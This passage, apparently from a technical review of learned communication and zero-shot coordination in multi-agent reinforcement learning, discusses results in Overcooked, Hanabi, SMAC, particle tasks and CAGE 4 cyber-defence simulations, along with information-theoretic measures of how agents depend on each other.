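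Lack of experience with unfamiliar situations also explained much of the trouble agents had with new partners in Overcooked, a popular test in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. Both cooks see the whole kitchen. In one layout, agents scored 199 with their own partners and 138 with strangers. Gessler and colleagues then started training episodes from situations that arose when different agents played together, while still training each agent only with its own partner. Scores with strangers rose to 193 in that layout and from 59 to 140 in the hardest one, without the agents needing new conventions.

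OvercookedV2 hides information to make conventions matter. Agents see only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes at random, and in some layouts only one agent can see the recipe. There is no separate message channel, so the informed agent has to signal through its movements or by placing ingredients where its partner can see them. In the "grounded" layouts, it can also press a button that reveals the recipe, for a penalty. The "test-time" layouts have no such button, but both agents learn whether a delivery was correct, so partners that did not train together can work out a code as they play. The "demo" layouts have neither the button nor this feedback, and an agent has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

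The table gives agents' scores on the simple layout of each kind, first with the partners they trained with and then with partners they did not. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative. Other-play is a training method that makes interchangeable things, such as two ingredients, look different to each agent in every episode, so agents can't form a habit like "onion means yes".

| Method | Grounded | Test-time | Demo |
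|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154, −55 | 145, −81 | 172, 36 |
| Self-play with varied starting situations | 156, −17 | 161, −55 | 170, 112 |
| Other-play | 122, 4 | 121, −3 | 149, 47 |

Varied starting situations closed more than half of the gap in the demo layout but little of it in the other two. Those failures came largely from private conventions. In recordings of the games, agents signaled by putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and unfamiliar partners either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

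### Hanabi and the cost of a private code

Agents often have a good reason to invent a private code. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes another game with a cat and a dog. Alice can send "on" or "off" for free, pay 3 points to show Bob the animal, or quit and earn 1 point. Bob then guesses the animal, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quits and earns 1 point. A trained pair does best by using "on" for one animal and "off" for the other, which earns 10. But there are two such codes, and partners who use different ones earn −10. If both codes are equally common, agents trained separately average 0 when paired. Showing the animal earns only 7, but it works with any partner who understands the rules.

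Hanabi has the same tension on a larger scale. It is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers. Hints are always true, but good players also attach extra meaning to which hint a partner chose. The maximum score is 25. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with IPPO and varied the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly a policy is rewarded for staying random. More randomness makes it harder for two agents to settle on an arbitrary habit. After training, the agents always took their most probable action.

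| Players | Low entropy: with partners | Low entropy: with strangers | High entropy: with partners | High entropy: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With low entropy, four players were nearly perfect as a team when they had trained together, but almost useless when each came from a different training run. Self-play scores did not reveal this problem. High entropy nearly closed the gap, except with five players. The researchers prove that, in a simplified setting without neural networks, enough entropy always leads to the same policy, whatever the starting point.

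That policy may be poor. If showing the animal loses 8 points instead of 3, Alice still scores 2 points by showing it and only 1 by quitting. But high entropy also makes Bob's guess unreliable, so Alice learns to quit. In Yokai, the gap closed only at entropy so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

### Training agents to talk to strangers

An earlier approach trained agents to learn a new code during a game. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) used a game with a teacher, a student, three objects and five symbols. In the first three steps, both agents see each object in turn while the teacher sends a symbol for it. The teacher then sends a symbol for an object that only it can see, and the student has to name the object. Agents trained in the ordinary way always named the right object with their training partners,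 but did so only 39% of the time with strangers, where guessing would give 33%. They had stored a fixed code in their weights and ignored the symbols sent in the first three steps.

The researchers then randomised the channel during training in one of two ways. Channel permutation randomly renamed all the symbols for each episode and kept the new names until the episode ended. The student couldn't memorise a fixed code, so it had to learn from the lesson, and accuracy with strangers rose to 96%. Message mutation replaced each symbol with a random one 30% of the time, so the teacher also had to notice which symbol the student had received. Accuracy with strangers was 98%, but this came from only six pairings, compared with 30 for permutation. When the channel replaced every symbol, accuracy fell to 49% because the teachers never had to learn to give each object its own symbol.

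This method needs something within the episode that links symbols to meanings, which the standard speaker–listener task lacks. The speaker sees only a colour, and the listener never finds out during an episode whether it went to the right place. If the symbols changed names every episode, a listener without memory could learn nothing from them. In rover–tower, the tower can see its rover move, so a tower with memory could in principle send a symbol, watch what the rover does and work out the rover's code. Iqbal and Sha's towers have no memory, so they couldn't do this.

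Agents can also reach a shared code when some messages take less energy to send than others and some meanings are more common. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) show in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* that there can then be a single best code, which independently trained agents can all discover. If they try to save energy, they should use the lowest-energy message for the most common meaning. In the particle tasks, symbols take no energy to send and every target is equally likely, so agents have no such basis for choosing the same code.

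Removing arbitrary habits doesn't always leave agents with something to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game where two agents must pick the same card out of five. Other-play can stop a pair from always picking green, but then they have no basis for choosing another card, and two agents choosing at random would match one time in five. The paper's method gives each agent a map of where its partner's network was focusing one step earlier, and trains the agents to focus on the same objects. It had the highest cross-play scores in the card game, in a foraging task and in one OvercookedV2 layout. The method also adds a channel inside the agents' networks, so the gain comes from extra information as well as better habits.

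The best results with unfamiliar partners in OvercookedV2 now come from programs written by language models, rather than from agents trained on the task in the usual way. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gave each model programming tools and two hours to write a policy as a program. The model could test its program only against itself, but the program was meant to work well with others written independently. The finished programs then played without the models. On the same three simple layouts as before, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 134, 172 and 196 with programs from other runs, compared with 134, 174 and 200 with themselves. Programs by different models also worked well together.

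In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also tested agents with two kinds of outside partner: bots trained on records of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions that human players have written down. Off-belief learning (OBL) makes an agent interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, so the actions can't carry private meanings. The hybrid agent is a neural network that learns by self-play while imitating a program written by GPT-6 Astra.

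| Two-player agent | Own partner | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first row shows that high cross-play scores between seeds do not guarantee good play with other kinds of partners. These agents played almost perfectly with agents from other runs but scored 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. They shared a way of playing only with agents trained by the same method. The programs that had the conventions written down did far better with the bot, and the hybrid combined this advantage with the neural networks' strength in self-play.

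The language models may also share habits from their training data, which would help their programs coordinate. Chirra and colleagues tested for memorised solutions and found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 layouts, although its programs beat every earlier method on them. Even without memorised solutions, two models can make similar assumptions about what a sensible partner would do.

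Such habits could determine which symbol stands for which landmark in the speaker–listener task before any training. The three symbols are interchangeable under the task's rules, but the software numbers them and always lists the landmarks in the same order. Two programmers, or two language models, would probably both use the first symbol for the first landmark. Their programs would then pass a cross-play test, and a shuffling test would show that the listener relied on the symbols, even though neither program had learned a code from its partner.

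## Audits of trained agents and surveys of the benchmarks

Altering a trained team's messages tests one team on one task. Researchers can audit a whole set of tasks by training standard agents on each one and measuring what the agents' actions depend on. This can show that agents score well without the abilities a task is supposed to test. For example, if agents can win without observing anything, they can also win without messages.

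### Battles won without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battles in which each agent controls one unit and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Units can see only a limited distance, so many researchers have used SMAC to test teamwork under partial observability. It has no message channel, so researchers studying communication have to add one, usually inside the agents' networks.

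In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much SMAC agents need to see. If a task always starts in the same state and always responds to the same actions in the same way, no policy can beat the best fixed sequence of actions. To follow such a sequence, an agent needs to know only which agent it is and the current step. Ellis and colleagues trained agents that received only this information during a battle. They used MAPPO, and also tried QMIX on the maps that MAPPO didn't completely solve this way.

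On several maps, the MAPPO agents that saw nothing did as well as agents with normal sight. On others, such as one with eight units against nine, they won less often than agents with sight but still won many battles. QMIX agents also did well without sight on a map where the MAPPO agents had learned nothing. Both methods failed without sight on only four of the 14 maps.

An agent that receives no observations can't receive a message or watch a partner, so its wins come from a plan stored in its weights. If a team with a message channel wins on a map where such agents also win, the win alone is not evidence that its messages matter. Where agents with observations do better, the difference may come entirely from what each unit sees for itself.

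Ellis and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce QMIX's estimates of the team's future reward from the step number alone. Its error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of the battle and about 15% at worst, so the battles evidently unfold in much the same way each time.

They call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something relevant to another agent's actions that the other agent neither knows nor can infer. The target's colour in the speaker–listener task meets this definition. SMAC mostly doesn't, because units can see further than they can shoot and both armies start close together, so a unit can approach and attack the enemies it sees.

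The redesigned benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes each team's unit types and starting positions for every battle. It also gives each unit type its own sight and attack range, close to those in the real game. Agents without observations didn't learn a good policy on any of its maps.

Random teams force agents to use their observations, but they don't ensure that one agent has information another needs. Ellis and colleagues therefore added battles of six agents against five enemies in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it. Each other agent has a probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the battle. They also removed a list that told agents which enemies were within range, because hiding enemies made little difference when agents had the list.

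Teams came close to winning consistently in several of these battles at $p = 1$ and did poorly at $p = 0$. The difference is roughly the most a message channel could add. Teams did about as badly at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0$, so Ellis and colleagues suggest that a code would have to be fairly reliable to help. The agents had no channel in these tests and could signal only through their actions.

### Measures of dependence

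*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* extends the audit to 37 tasks and adds numerical measures of how agents depend on their memories and on each other. The researchers trained agents with IPPO and MAPPO, using networks with and without memory, with ten seeds for each combination. They tuned the settings for each task and gave every agent its own network.

Most of the measures use conditional mutual information, $\mathbb{I}(X; Y \mid Z)$, which is how much learning $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ when $Z$ is already known. In the table, $O_t^i$ and $A_t^i$ are agent $i$'s observation and action at step $t$, and $\tau_{t-1}^i$ is everything it observed and did up to the previous step. $K_t^i$ is the same record with the current observation added. $H_t^i$ is the agent's memory, meaning the internal state of a network with memory or a window of recent observations for a network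 without one. $J$ is the average return and $T$ is the number of steps.

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from memory | $J(\pi_{\text{memory}}) - J(\pi_{\text{no memory}})$ | How much more agents with memory earn, for the same seed and training method |
| Use of the current observation | $\mathbb{I}(O_t^i; A_t^i)$ | How well an agent's current observation predicts its action |
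| Use of history | $\mathbb{I}(H_t^i; A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$ | How much the agent's past adds to that prediction |
| Private information flow | $\mathbb{I}(K_t^i; A_t^j \mid K_t^j)$ | How much agent $i$'s information adds to a prediction of agent $j$'s action from $j$'s own information |
| Same-step coupling | $\mathbb{I}(A_t^i; A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j)$ | How far two agents' simultaneous actions go together beyond what their current observations explain |
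| Directed influence | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{I}(\tau_{t-1}^i; A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$ | How much agent $i$'s past adds to a prediction of agent $j$'s next action from $j$'s own past |

The researchers divide each information measure by the uncertainty that remains about the action given the conditioning information, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. They count the gain from memory only if it is statistically significant. For example, if memory helped in all ten matched runs, the probability of that happening by chance would be $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand.

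Same-step coupling can occur without communication. Suppose two robots choose their meeting place by the weather, which they can observe only at the first step. Their later moves would match in a way that their current observations don't explain.

Unlike directed influence, private information flow lets the prediction use agent $j$'s current observation. Suppose agent $j$ is a listener about to receive a symbol that tells it to go left or right, and it always obeys. An observer can't predict the direction from the listener's past alone but can with the speaker's past, so directed influence is at its maximum of 1 at that step. Once the observer also knows the symbol, the speaker's information adds nothing, so private information flow is zero.

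The same holds for any team whose members act separately. Agent $j$'s network chooses an action from $j$'s own history and current observation, plus its own random draw. An observer who knows all of $j$'s inputs can't predict the action any better by also looking at agent $i$, because any message from $i$ is already among those inputs. The exact value of private information flow is therefore zero in every task, and any positive estimate must come from the estimation method.

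An estimator can't extract everything that $j$'s history reveals about its next action from a finite number of episodes. If agent $i$ sees much of the same scene, $i$'s data can supply some of what the estimator missed. A positive result may therefore reflect overlapping views, even if neither agent holds information the other lacks.

This kind of error can be large. A network without memory can't use its history, so its true score for use of history is zero. But in a task where each of four agents controls one leg of a simulated robot, IPPO agents without memory scored 0.46, compared with 0.02 for agents with memory.

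### The comparison with shuffled data

The estimates could be above zero even when the variables were independent. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated every measure. Shuffling keeps how often the agent takes each action but breaks any connection with what was happening at the time. A measure counted as present in a task only if its value on the real data exceeded its average on the shuffled data.

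Comparing the results with those from shuffled data corrects for errors that arise even when the data contain no pattern. It doesn't correct for the error in private information flow. On real data, an estimator that incompletely measures how an agent's actions depend on its own observations can count some of that dependence as dependence on a partner. Shuffling removes the dependence on the agent's own observations, so this error doesn't occur in the shuffled data.

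The researchers took the highest value among the agents in each run and counted a property as present if any combination of training method and network showed it. They chose this rule so that they would call a property absent only if no agent showed it under any combination. However, the rule can easily count a property as present by chance. If an estimate were equally likely to fall above or below its baseline, at least one of four independent combinations would pass 94% of the time.

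### Results for the 37 tasks

The tasks include SMAX, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles, and MaBrax, in which several agents control parts of one simulated robot. The table gives the number of tasks that had each property.

| Tasks | Total | Memory helped | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
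| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 (43.2%) | 26 (70.3%) | 24 (64.9%) | 30 (81.1%) |

Agents' use of history exceeded the shuffled baseline in all 37 tasks, but memory significantly raised the return in only 16. The researchers conclude that agents often keep track of past information that brings them no extra reward. Memory lowered the return in some tasks, and in one Overcooked layout agents with memory scored a median of 220 points lower than those without it.

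Memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps, which can be consistent with the finding that some StarCraft maps don't require sight. An agent playing back a fixed sequence of actions has to know what step it is. Ellis and colleagues gave their agents the step number, but a network with memory can learn to count steps. On maps that always start the same way, the gain from memory could therefore come partly from keeping time, without any inference about hidden enemies.

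Same-step coupling appeared on four of the nine original SMAX maps and on none of the three SMACv2-style maps, as one would expect if random teams and starting positions prevent agents from memorising a joint plan. Directed influence appeared in ten tasks without same-step coupling, so agents can depend on what a partner did earlier without matching its actions at the same step.

Private information flow appeared in one of five tasks in Overcooked, where both cooks see everything, and in nine of 11 in OvercookedV2, whose designers deliberately hid information. The researchers regard this as a check that their measure works. The difference suggests that the estimates are related to hidden information in some way, but it could also arise because an estimator has more trouble using a long history of partial views than a single complete view, so a partner's data helps it more.

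The Hanabi result fits the argument that the exact value of private information flow is zero. Hanabi depends on private information more than most games, yet the measured flow didn't exceed the baseline. The hints a player uses are already part of its own history, so a partner's knowledge of the cards can't improve a prediction of the player's actions that already uses that history. A low value is therefore no evidence that messages are unimportant.

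Private information flow was present in two thirds of the original SMAX maps and the same share of the SMACv2-style maps. The researchers suggest that the redesign may not have made private information more important, as it was meant to. However, they tested the battles with 5, 10 and 20 units, while Ellis and colleagues relied on separate six-against-five battles to give agents information that others lacked.

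### Three particle tasks under the same measures

The particle tasks were the only group in which every task met all four criteria. The median gains from memory on the three tasks were 14.84 points for speaker–listener, 6.50 for the reference task and 2.50 for cooperative navigation.

Lowe and colleagues' pairs learned a code for speaker–listener without memory, so the large gain from memory doesn't show that the task requires it. Returns in this task are never above zero, so a median gain of 14.84 means at least half of the pairs without memory scored below −14.8. If the scores count one agent's reward, those pairs did worse than the silent limit of −11.1. Many of them probably failed to learn a useful code, though they wouldn't have needed memory to use one.

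The researchers then followed the measures during training for MAPPO agents with memory:

| Task | Symbols available | Use of history | Private information flow | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker–listener | 3 | About 0.10, rising during training | Below cooperative navigation | Highest of the three, above 0.15 |
| Reference | 10 | Lowest of the three, falling to about 0.06 | Low | Low |
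| Cooperative navigation | None | Highest of the three | Highest of the three | About 0.12 |

They attribute the differences to how each task restricts information. In speaker–listener, the listener learns about the target only through a narrow channel, so its behaviour depends strongly on the speaker's past. In the reference task, agents have a wider channel and can receive the information they need at every step, so they mostly react to their current observation.

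The comparison between the narrow and wide channels is suggestive, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. The speaker–listener channel is narrow but large enough for its task, and each agent in the reference task chooses among 50 actions instead of the listener's five. If an agent uses several symbols for the same landmark, its choice among them adds uncertainty that its partner's past cannot explain, which lowers the scaled measure. To isolate the effect of channel width, researchers would have to vary the number of symbols within one task.

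The value of 0.15 for speaker–listener is also easy to underrate, because a listener can depend completely on the speaker and still have a modest directed-influence score when the measure is averaged over an episode. Once the listener has followed a symbol for a few steps, its own past shows where it is going, so the speaker's past adds little to the prediction.

### Dependence without a channel

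Cooperative navigation met all four criteria, including private information flow and directed influence. Yet Kilinc and Montana concluded that agents in the original task don't need to communicate, and the task has no communication channel. Both findings can hold because the measures detect any statistical dependence between agents, including dependence that arises from seeing each other.

If agent 1 turns towards the red landmark and agent 2, seeing this, heads for the blue one, agent 1's past helps predict agent 2's next move. Directed influence is then positive, although neither agent has sent a message. Private information flow can also appear high because all three agents observe almost the same scene from different positions, and the extra views may improve the estimator's predictions.

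In speaker–listener, nothing the listener sees reveals the target, so if the speaker's past truly helps predict where the listener goes, the listener must be responding to the symbols. Directed influence is similar in speaker–listener (0.15) and cooperative navigation (0.12), but it has different causes, which can be identified only from the rules of the two tasks.

An experiment with noisy observations supports the view that agents in cooperative navigation rely on sight. The researchers added random noise, up to half of each input's normal variation, to the observations of agents trained with IPPO without memory. The return fell more in cooperative navigation than in the reference task. The researchers expected this because cooperative navigation had scored higher for use of the current observation. The noise blurred the landmarks as well as the other agents, so the test doesn't show how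 much of the loss came from agents seeing each other less clearly.

Kilinc and Montana altered cooperative navigation to create versions in which only one agent observed the true landmarks. When the agent with this information changed between episodes, teams that couldn't share observations moved towards the middle of the plane. Even the agent with the true positions failed to learn sensible behaviour, because its partners' arbitrary moves made the reward noisy.

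A team with a built-in rule for sharing the right observation could solve all six versions, and agents that had to learn when to share did almost as well. Agents that received everyone's observations, true and false, did well only in the simplest version and failed completely when the informed agent changed during an episode.

Teams completed the task without always making the right sharing decisions, even in the hardest version, where each agent has its own landmark and the informed agents change during an episode. In that version, individual sharing decisions were right 64.23% of the time, and all of them were right at once 28.98% of the time, compared with 26.5% for three independent decisions with the same accuracy.

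*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* warns that its measures describe the behaviour of policies trained with IPPO and MAPPO, not the best or worst behaviour a task allows, so stronger or weaker methods could give different results for the same task. The paper also cautions that its estimates are biased, especially for long histories and large action sets, and that borderline results should be interpreted carefully.

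The rule for counting directed influence describes a positive result as genuine causal influence. A later caveat, the most important one for communication, is that the measures quantify statistical dependence and don't establish cause. The caveat is the safer reading, because only tests that alter the messages can establish that a message caused an action.

### Tasks that researchers use to test communication

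In their survey of learned communication, Zhu and colleagues call StarCraft one of the most popular test environments, but they don't count how often studies use each task. They compare 32 methods along nine dimensions, such as who receives messages, what the messages contain and how agents combine them. None covers the tasks researchers tested the methods on or the evidence that the agents used their messages.

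Few of the surveyed methods were designed for channels like the tower's, which has five symbols. In 22 of the 32, training passes corrections from the receiver back through the message to the sender. The other ten learn at least part of their communication from rewards or a similar signal. Nine methods address limited bandwidth, and only two address noise in the channel. Researchers who add a small set of symbols to a task are therefore often testing methods under conditions they were not designed for.

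Zhu and colleagues also write that the effect of a learned code is intractable to evaluate, because it is hard to tell whether a gain came from the messages or from the agents' other actions. This is fair for StarCraft, where the best score a team could get without messages is hard to calculate, but too pessimistic for speaker–listener, where that score follows from the rules.

Broad comparisons of learning methods include few tasks that require messages. Papoudakis and colleagues used 25 tasks in their benchmark but identified only speaker–listener as requiring communication. They describe their other three particle tasks as fully observable, and they list the other learners' changing behaviour as the main difficulty of the particle tasks. A method's average rank in such a benchmark mostly measures how well its agents coordinate without messages.

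Researchers also tend to rely on a single benchmark. A 2022 study by Gorsane and colleagues, cited by Ellis and colleagues, found that papers at leading conferences most commonly evaluated their methods on only one. Authors often rely on the variety of scenarios within a benchmark, but the scenarios may share a flaw, as many SMAC maps do. Ellis and colleagues recommend testing on several benchmarks where possible. For a study of communication, a second benchmark helps most if it hides information that only a partner can supply. Adding speaker–listener to a set of StarCraft maps would therefore reveal more about an agent's messages than adding another map that the agent can win with a memorised plan.

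## Cyber-defence simulations, robots and language-model agents

In the particle tasks, researchers choose the number of symbols to make the problem interesting, but in other settings the limit comes from the application, such as a narrow link between secured parts of a computer network or the radio time that mobile robots share. Researchers have tested message-sending agents in simulated network defence, on physical robots and in teams that include language models. These settings are more realistic, but most of the tests provide weaker evidence that agents use their messages, because the best possible score of a silent team is hard to calculate and few of the studies trained a silent team for comparison.

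### Five defenders and an 8-bit message

CAGE Challenge 4 is a public competition in automated network defence. TTCP, a collaboration among defence research agencies from several allied countries, released it in February 2024. It runs in CybORG, a simulator of computer networks under attack. The network has a headquarters with three zones and two deployed networks with two zones each, and each zone has 4 to 16 machines. Four defenders guard one zone each in the deployed networks, and a fifth guards all of headquarters. The attacker always keeps a foothold in a further zone, the contractor network, which has no defender.

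An episode lasts 500 steps. Scripted users work on every machine. The team loses points when these users can't work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine, so the highest possible return is 0. A defender can analyse a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious processes, restore a machine to a clean state, or allow or block traffic between its zone and another. Actions take time, and restoring a machine takes five steps, during which its users can't work.

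Each defender observes alerts only from the zones it guards. The table gives the length of each part of its observation, following TTCP's description.

| Part of the observation | Four single-zone defenders | Headquarters defender |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of the mission | 1 | 1 |
| Alerts and traffic rules for its own zones | 59 | 177 |
| Messages from the other four defenders | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 92 | 210 |

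At every step, each defender can broadcast eight bits to the others, and entrants decide what the bits mean. The message inputs stay at zero if nobody sends anything. Messages arrive even when firewalls block other traffic between the zones. According to the CAGE Challenge's *RLlib Wrapper* documentation, a program submits the team's actions and messages together and then receives the next observations. A message therefore can't affect a teammate's action until the next step, as in the particle tasks.

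Eight bits allow 256 messages, far more than the tower's five symbols, but the defenders also have more to report. The alerts for one zone take 32 bits, two for each of 16 possible machines, so a defender would need four steps to pass on a single step's alerts. Over an episode, each defender receives at most 16,000 bits, or 2 KB. The HiComm agents of Zhao and colleagues, which did well in a simulated network with episodes of the same length, received almost four times as much.

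Most of those alerts would be useless to a teammate anyway, because a defender can act only on its own machines and on traffic into and out of its zones. It gains little from knowing which machine in another zone has an intruder, but it might gain from knowing that the zone as a whole is unsafe, because it could then block traffic from there. A teammate could also report attacks coming from the receiver's own zone, which would reveal an intruder that the receiver's alerts had missed.

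### A strong team that sends nothing

The *Call for Submissions* (2024) from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) describes a challenge in which agents "must coordinate & communicate their strategy". *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, describes it more broadly as a test of whether multi-agent learning can defend a large network. But the rules don't require messages, and one of the best entries sent none.

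That entry was KEEP, from the company Cybermonic. It represents the network as a graph of connected machines, so the same policy can defend networks of different sizes. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes it as the highest-scoring policy in the challenge that wasn't a hand-written heuristic. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses KEEP as a baseline and notes that the submission did not implement the message channel.

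KEEP scored −193.68 on the challenge's leaderboard. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran the released agents and got −191.34. Since no team can score above 0, the best team with messages can beat the best silent team by at most about 191 points against the standard attacker. The actual gain is probably much smaller, because some losses are hard to avoid. For instance, users occasionally open phishing emails, which can give the attacker access to a new machine.

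Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, tested the channel directly by training agents with and without messages. They designed three kinds of message themselves:

- a 2-bit message that signals malicious activity in the sender's zone;
- an 8-bit message with two counts, one of infected processes and one of suspicious events;
- an 8-bit message that names the action the sender intends to take.

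The agents only had to learn to respond to a code they were given. Rigoni and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO agents and averaged the results over five runs. No kind of message significantly improved the results, and the 2-bit message made them worse. The two 8-bit messages helped early in training, but the advantage faded. Rigoni and colleagues suggest that the messages weren't useful enough, or that the agents settled too quickly on a mediocre policy.

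Both explanations are plausible. All three messages concern the sender's own zone or actions, and none is a warning about an intruder in a teammate's zone. The agents also scored below the best entries, and agents that still handle their own zones badly may gain little from information about other zones.

### Small gains in a noisy score

CAGE 4 scores vary so much that a modest benefit from messages would be hard to see. KEEP samples its actions from its policy's probabilities, and the challenge's evaluation script doesn't fix those random draws. Rice and colleagues found that two runs of the same policy on the same 100 simulated episodes can differ by up to 14.9 points.

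Training adds much more variation. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired training program, the resulting teams scored between −316.72 and −189.97. If other methods vary this much, two groups of five runs could easily differ by 40 points by chance. The comparison by Rigoni and colleagues could therefore have missed a moderate benefit from messages.

A useful message could also lead to a loss of points, because the simulator discards any order given to a defender that is still busy with an earlier action, without reporting an error. If the order was to restore a machine, the team still loses a point. The challenge's documented observation doesn't include whether the defender is busy. KEEP reads this information from elsewhere in the simulator, and when Rice and colleagues switched that check off, KEEP's score fell by 99.58 points per episode.

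Rigoni and colleagues' agents received observations of the documented sizes, 92 and 210 numbers, so they probably lacked this information. Suppose a teammate correctly warns such a defender about an intruder, and the defender responds by ordering a restore at each of the next four steps while it is still busy. The team loses four points and gains nothing.

Rice and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to estimate how much better information could improve the defence. They gave the defenders a scripted supervisor that reads the true state of the whole network. When the attacker controls a machine, the supervisor orders the responsible defender to restore it once that defender is free, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same defender. They tested the supervisor with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, a later team that scored about −130 and chooses its actions in two stages.

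Against the standard attacker, the supervisor raised KEEP's score by 12.5 points and H-MARL's by 3.3, and neither gain was clearly different from zero. Rice and colleagues then used a more aggressive attacker, which gains full control of machines faster and keeps returning to those it already holds. Without the supervisor, KEEP's score fell to −1,115.65. The supervisor recovered 67.3% of the extra loss for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL.

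A team with messages could outperform the supervisor. The supervisor observes more than all the defenders do together, but it can only order restores, while an informed defender could also block traffic or set up decoys. The result still suggests that extra information can help only a little against the standard attacker. A comparison of teams with and without messages would probably be more sensitive against the aggressive attacker.

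### One-bit messages in smaller networks

Other researchers have trained defenders to invent their own messages in CybORG, though in smaller networks than the one in CAGE 4. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) uses DIAL to train one defender for each part of the network against a scripted attacker that works its way towards an important server. After training, each message is a single bit, and a 0 means that nothing needs to be sent.

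The baseline is QMIX, which uses information about the whole network during training but whose agents don't exchange messages. The detection rate in the table is the probability that automatic monitoring detects an attack. Returns are averages with standard deviations, and less negative returns are better.

| Test | DIAL, one-bit messages | QMIX, no messages |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 95% detection | −4.9 ± 1.4 | −4.2 ± 1.1 |
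| Small network, 50% detection | −8.2 ± 1.5 | −7.3 ± 1.2 |
| The same, with messages unlocking analysis | −6.4 ± 0.9 | −7.1 ± 1.3 |
| The same, with blocking of traffic as well | −3.6 ± 0.8 | −7.8 ± 1.2 |
| The same, with ordinary users who cause false alarms | −18.4 ± 1.8 | −32.7 ± 2.3 |
| Large network, with blocking and unlocking | −26.4 ± 1.5 | −43.4 ± 4.6 |

DIAL did slightly worse than QMIX in the first two tests and better in the other four. The change coincided with a new rule that let defenders analyse a machine after receiving a message, as well as after seeing a threat in their own part of the network. Contractor and colleagues introduced the rule to help agents explore messages and actions together.

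The rule also lets messages directly change which actions the receiver can take, unlike symbols in the particle tasks. A defender that sent a 1 at every step would convey no information but would let its partner analyse machines at any time. QMIX agents receive no messages, so they never gain this option. Some or all of DIAL's advantage could therefore come from the additional actions. The study lacks the baseline needed to check this, a silent team that can analyse machines at any time.

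Increasing the number of bits didn't improve the results. Contractor and colleagues conclude that most information about the whole network is unnecessary once agents communicate well. But a sender needs only one bit to unlock its partner's analysis, so the result would look the same if the content of the messages hardly mattered. They saw some agents use the bit to warn of port scans, an early sign of an attack, but in the first three tests the agents didn't develop a consistent way of communicating.

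With blocking allowed, DIAL's losses were 54% smaller than QMIX's in the small network and 39% smaller in the large one. Its relative advantage was therefore greater in the small network, although Contractor and colleagues describe the advantage as marginal in small networks and significant in larger ones. The absolute gap grew from 4.2 to 17.0 points, but episodes in the large network lasted twice as long.

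### A firewall agent that can't see the attack

Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah (2026), in *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a small network of six machines in two parts. They trained the defenders with CommFormer, a method that learns which agents should receive information from which others. Researchers limit how many one-way links it can use. With three agents, for example, the table of senders and receivers has nine entries, so a limit of one third would allow three links.

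A limit on links is a poor measure of bandwidth, because each link carries a neural network's internal features, which are strings of real numbers. The agents also choose their actions one after another, and each choice is an input to the next agent's decision. This can give them another way to coordinate, so good teamwork isn't necessarily due to the messages.

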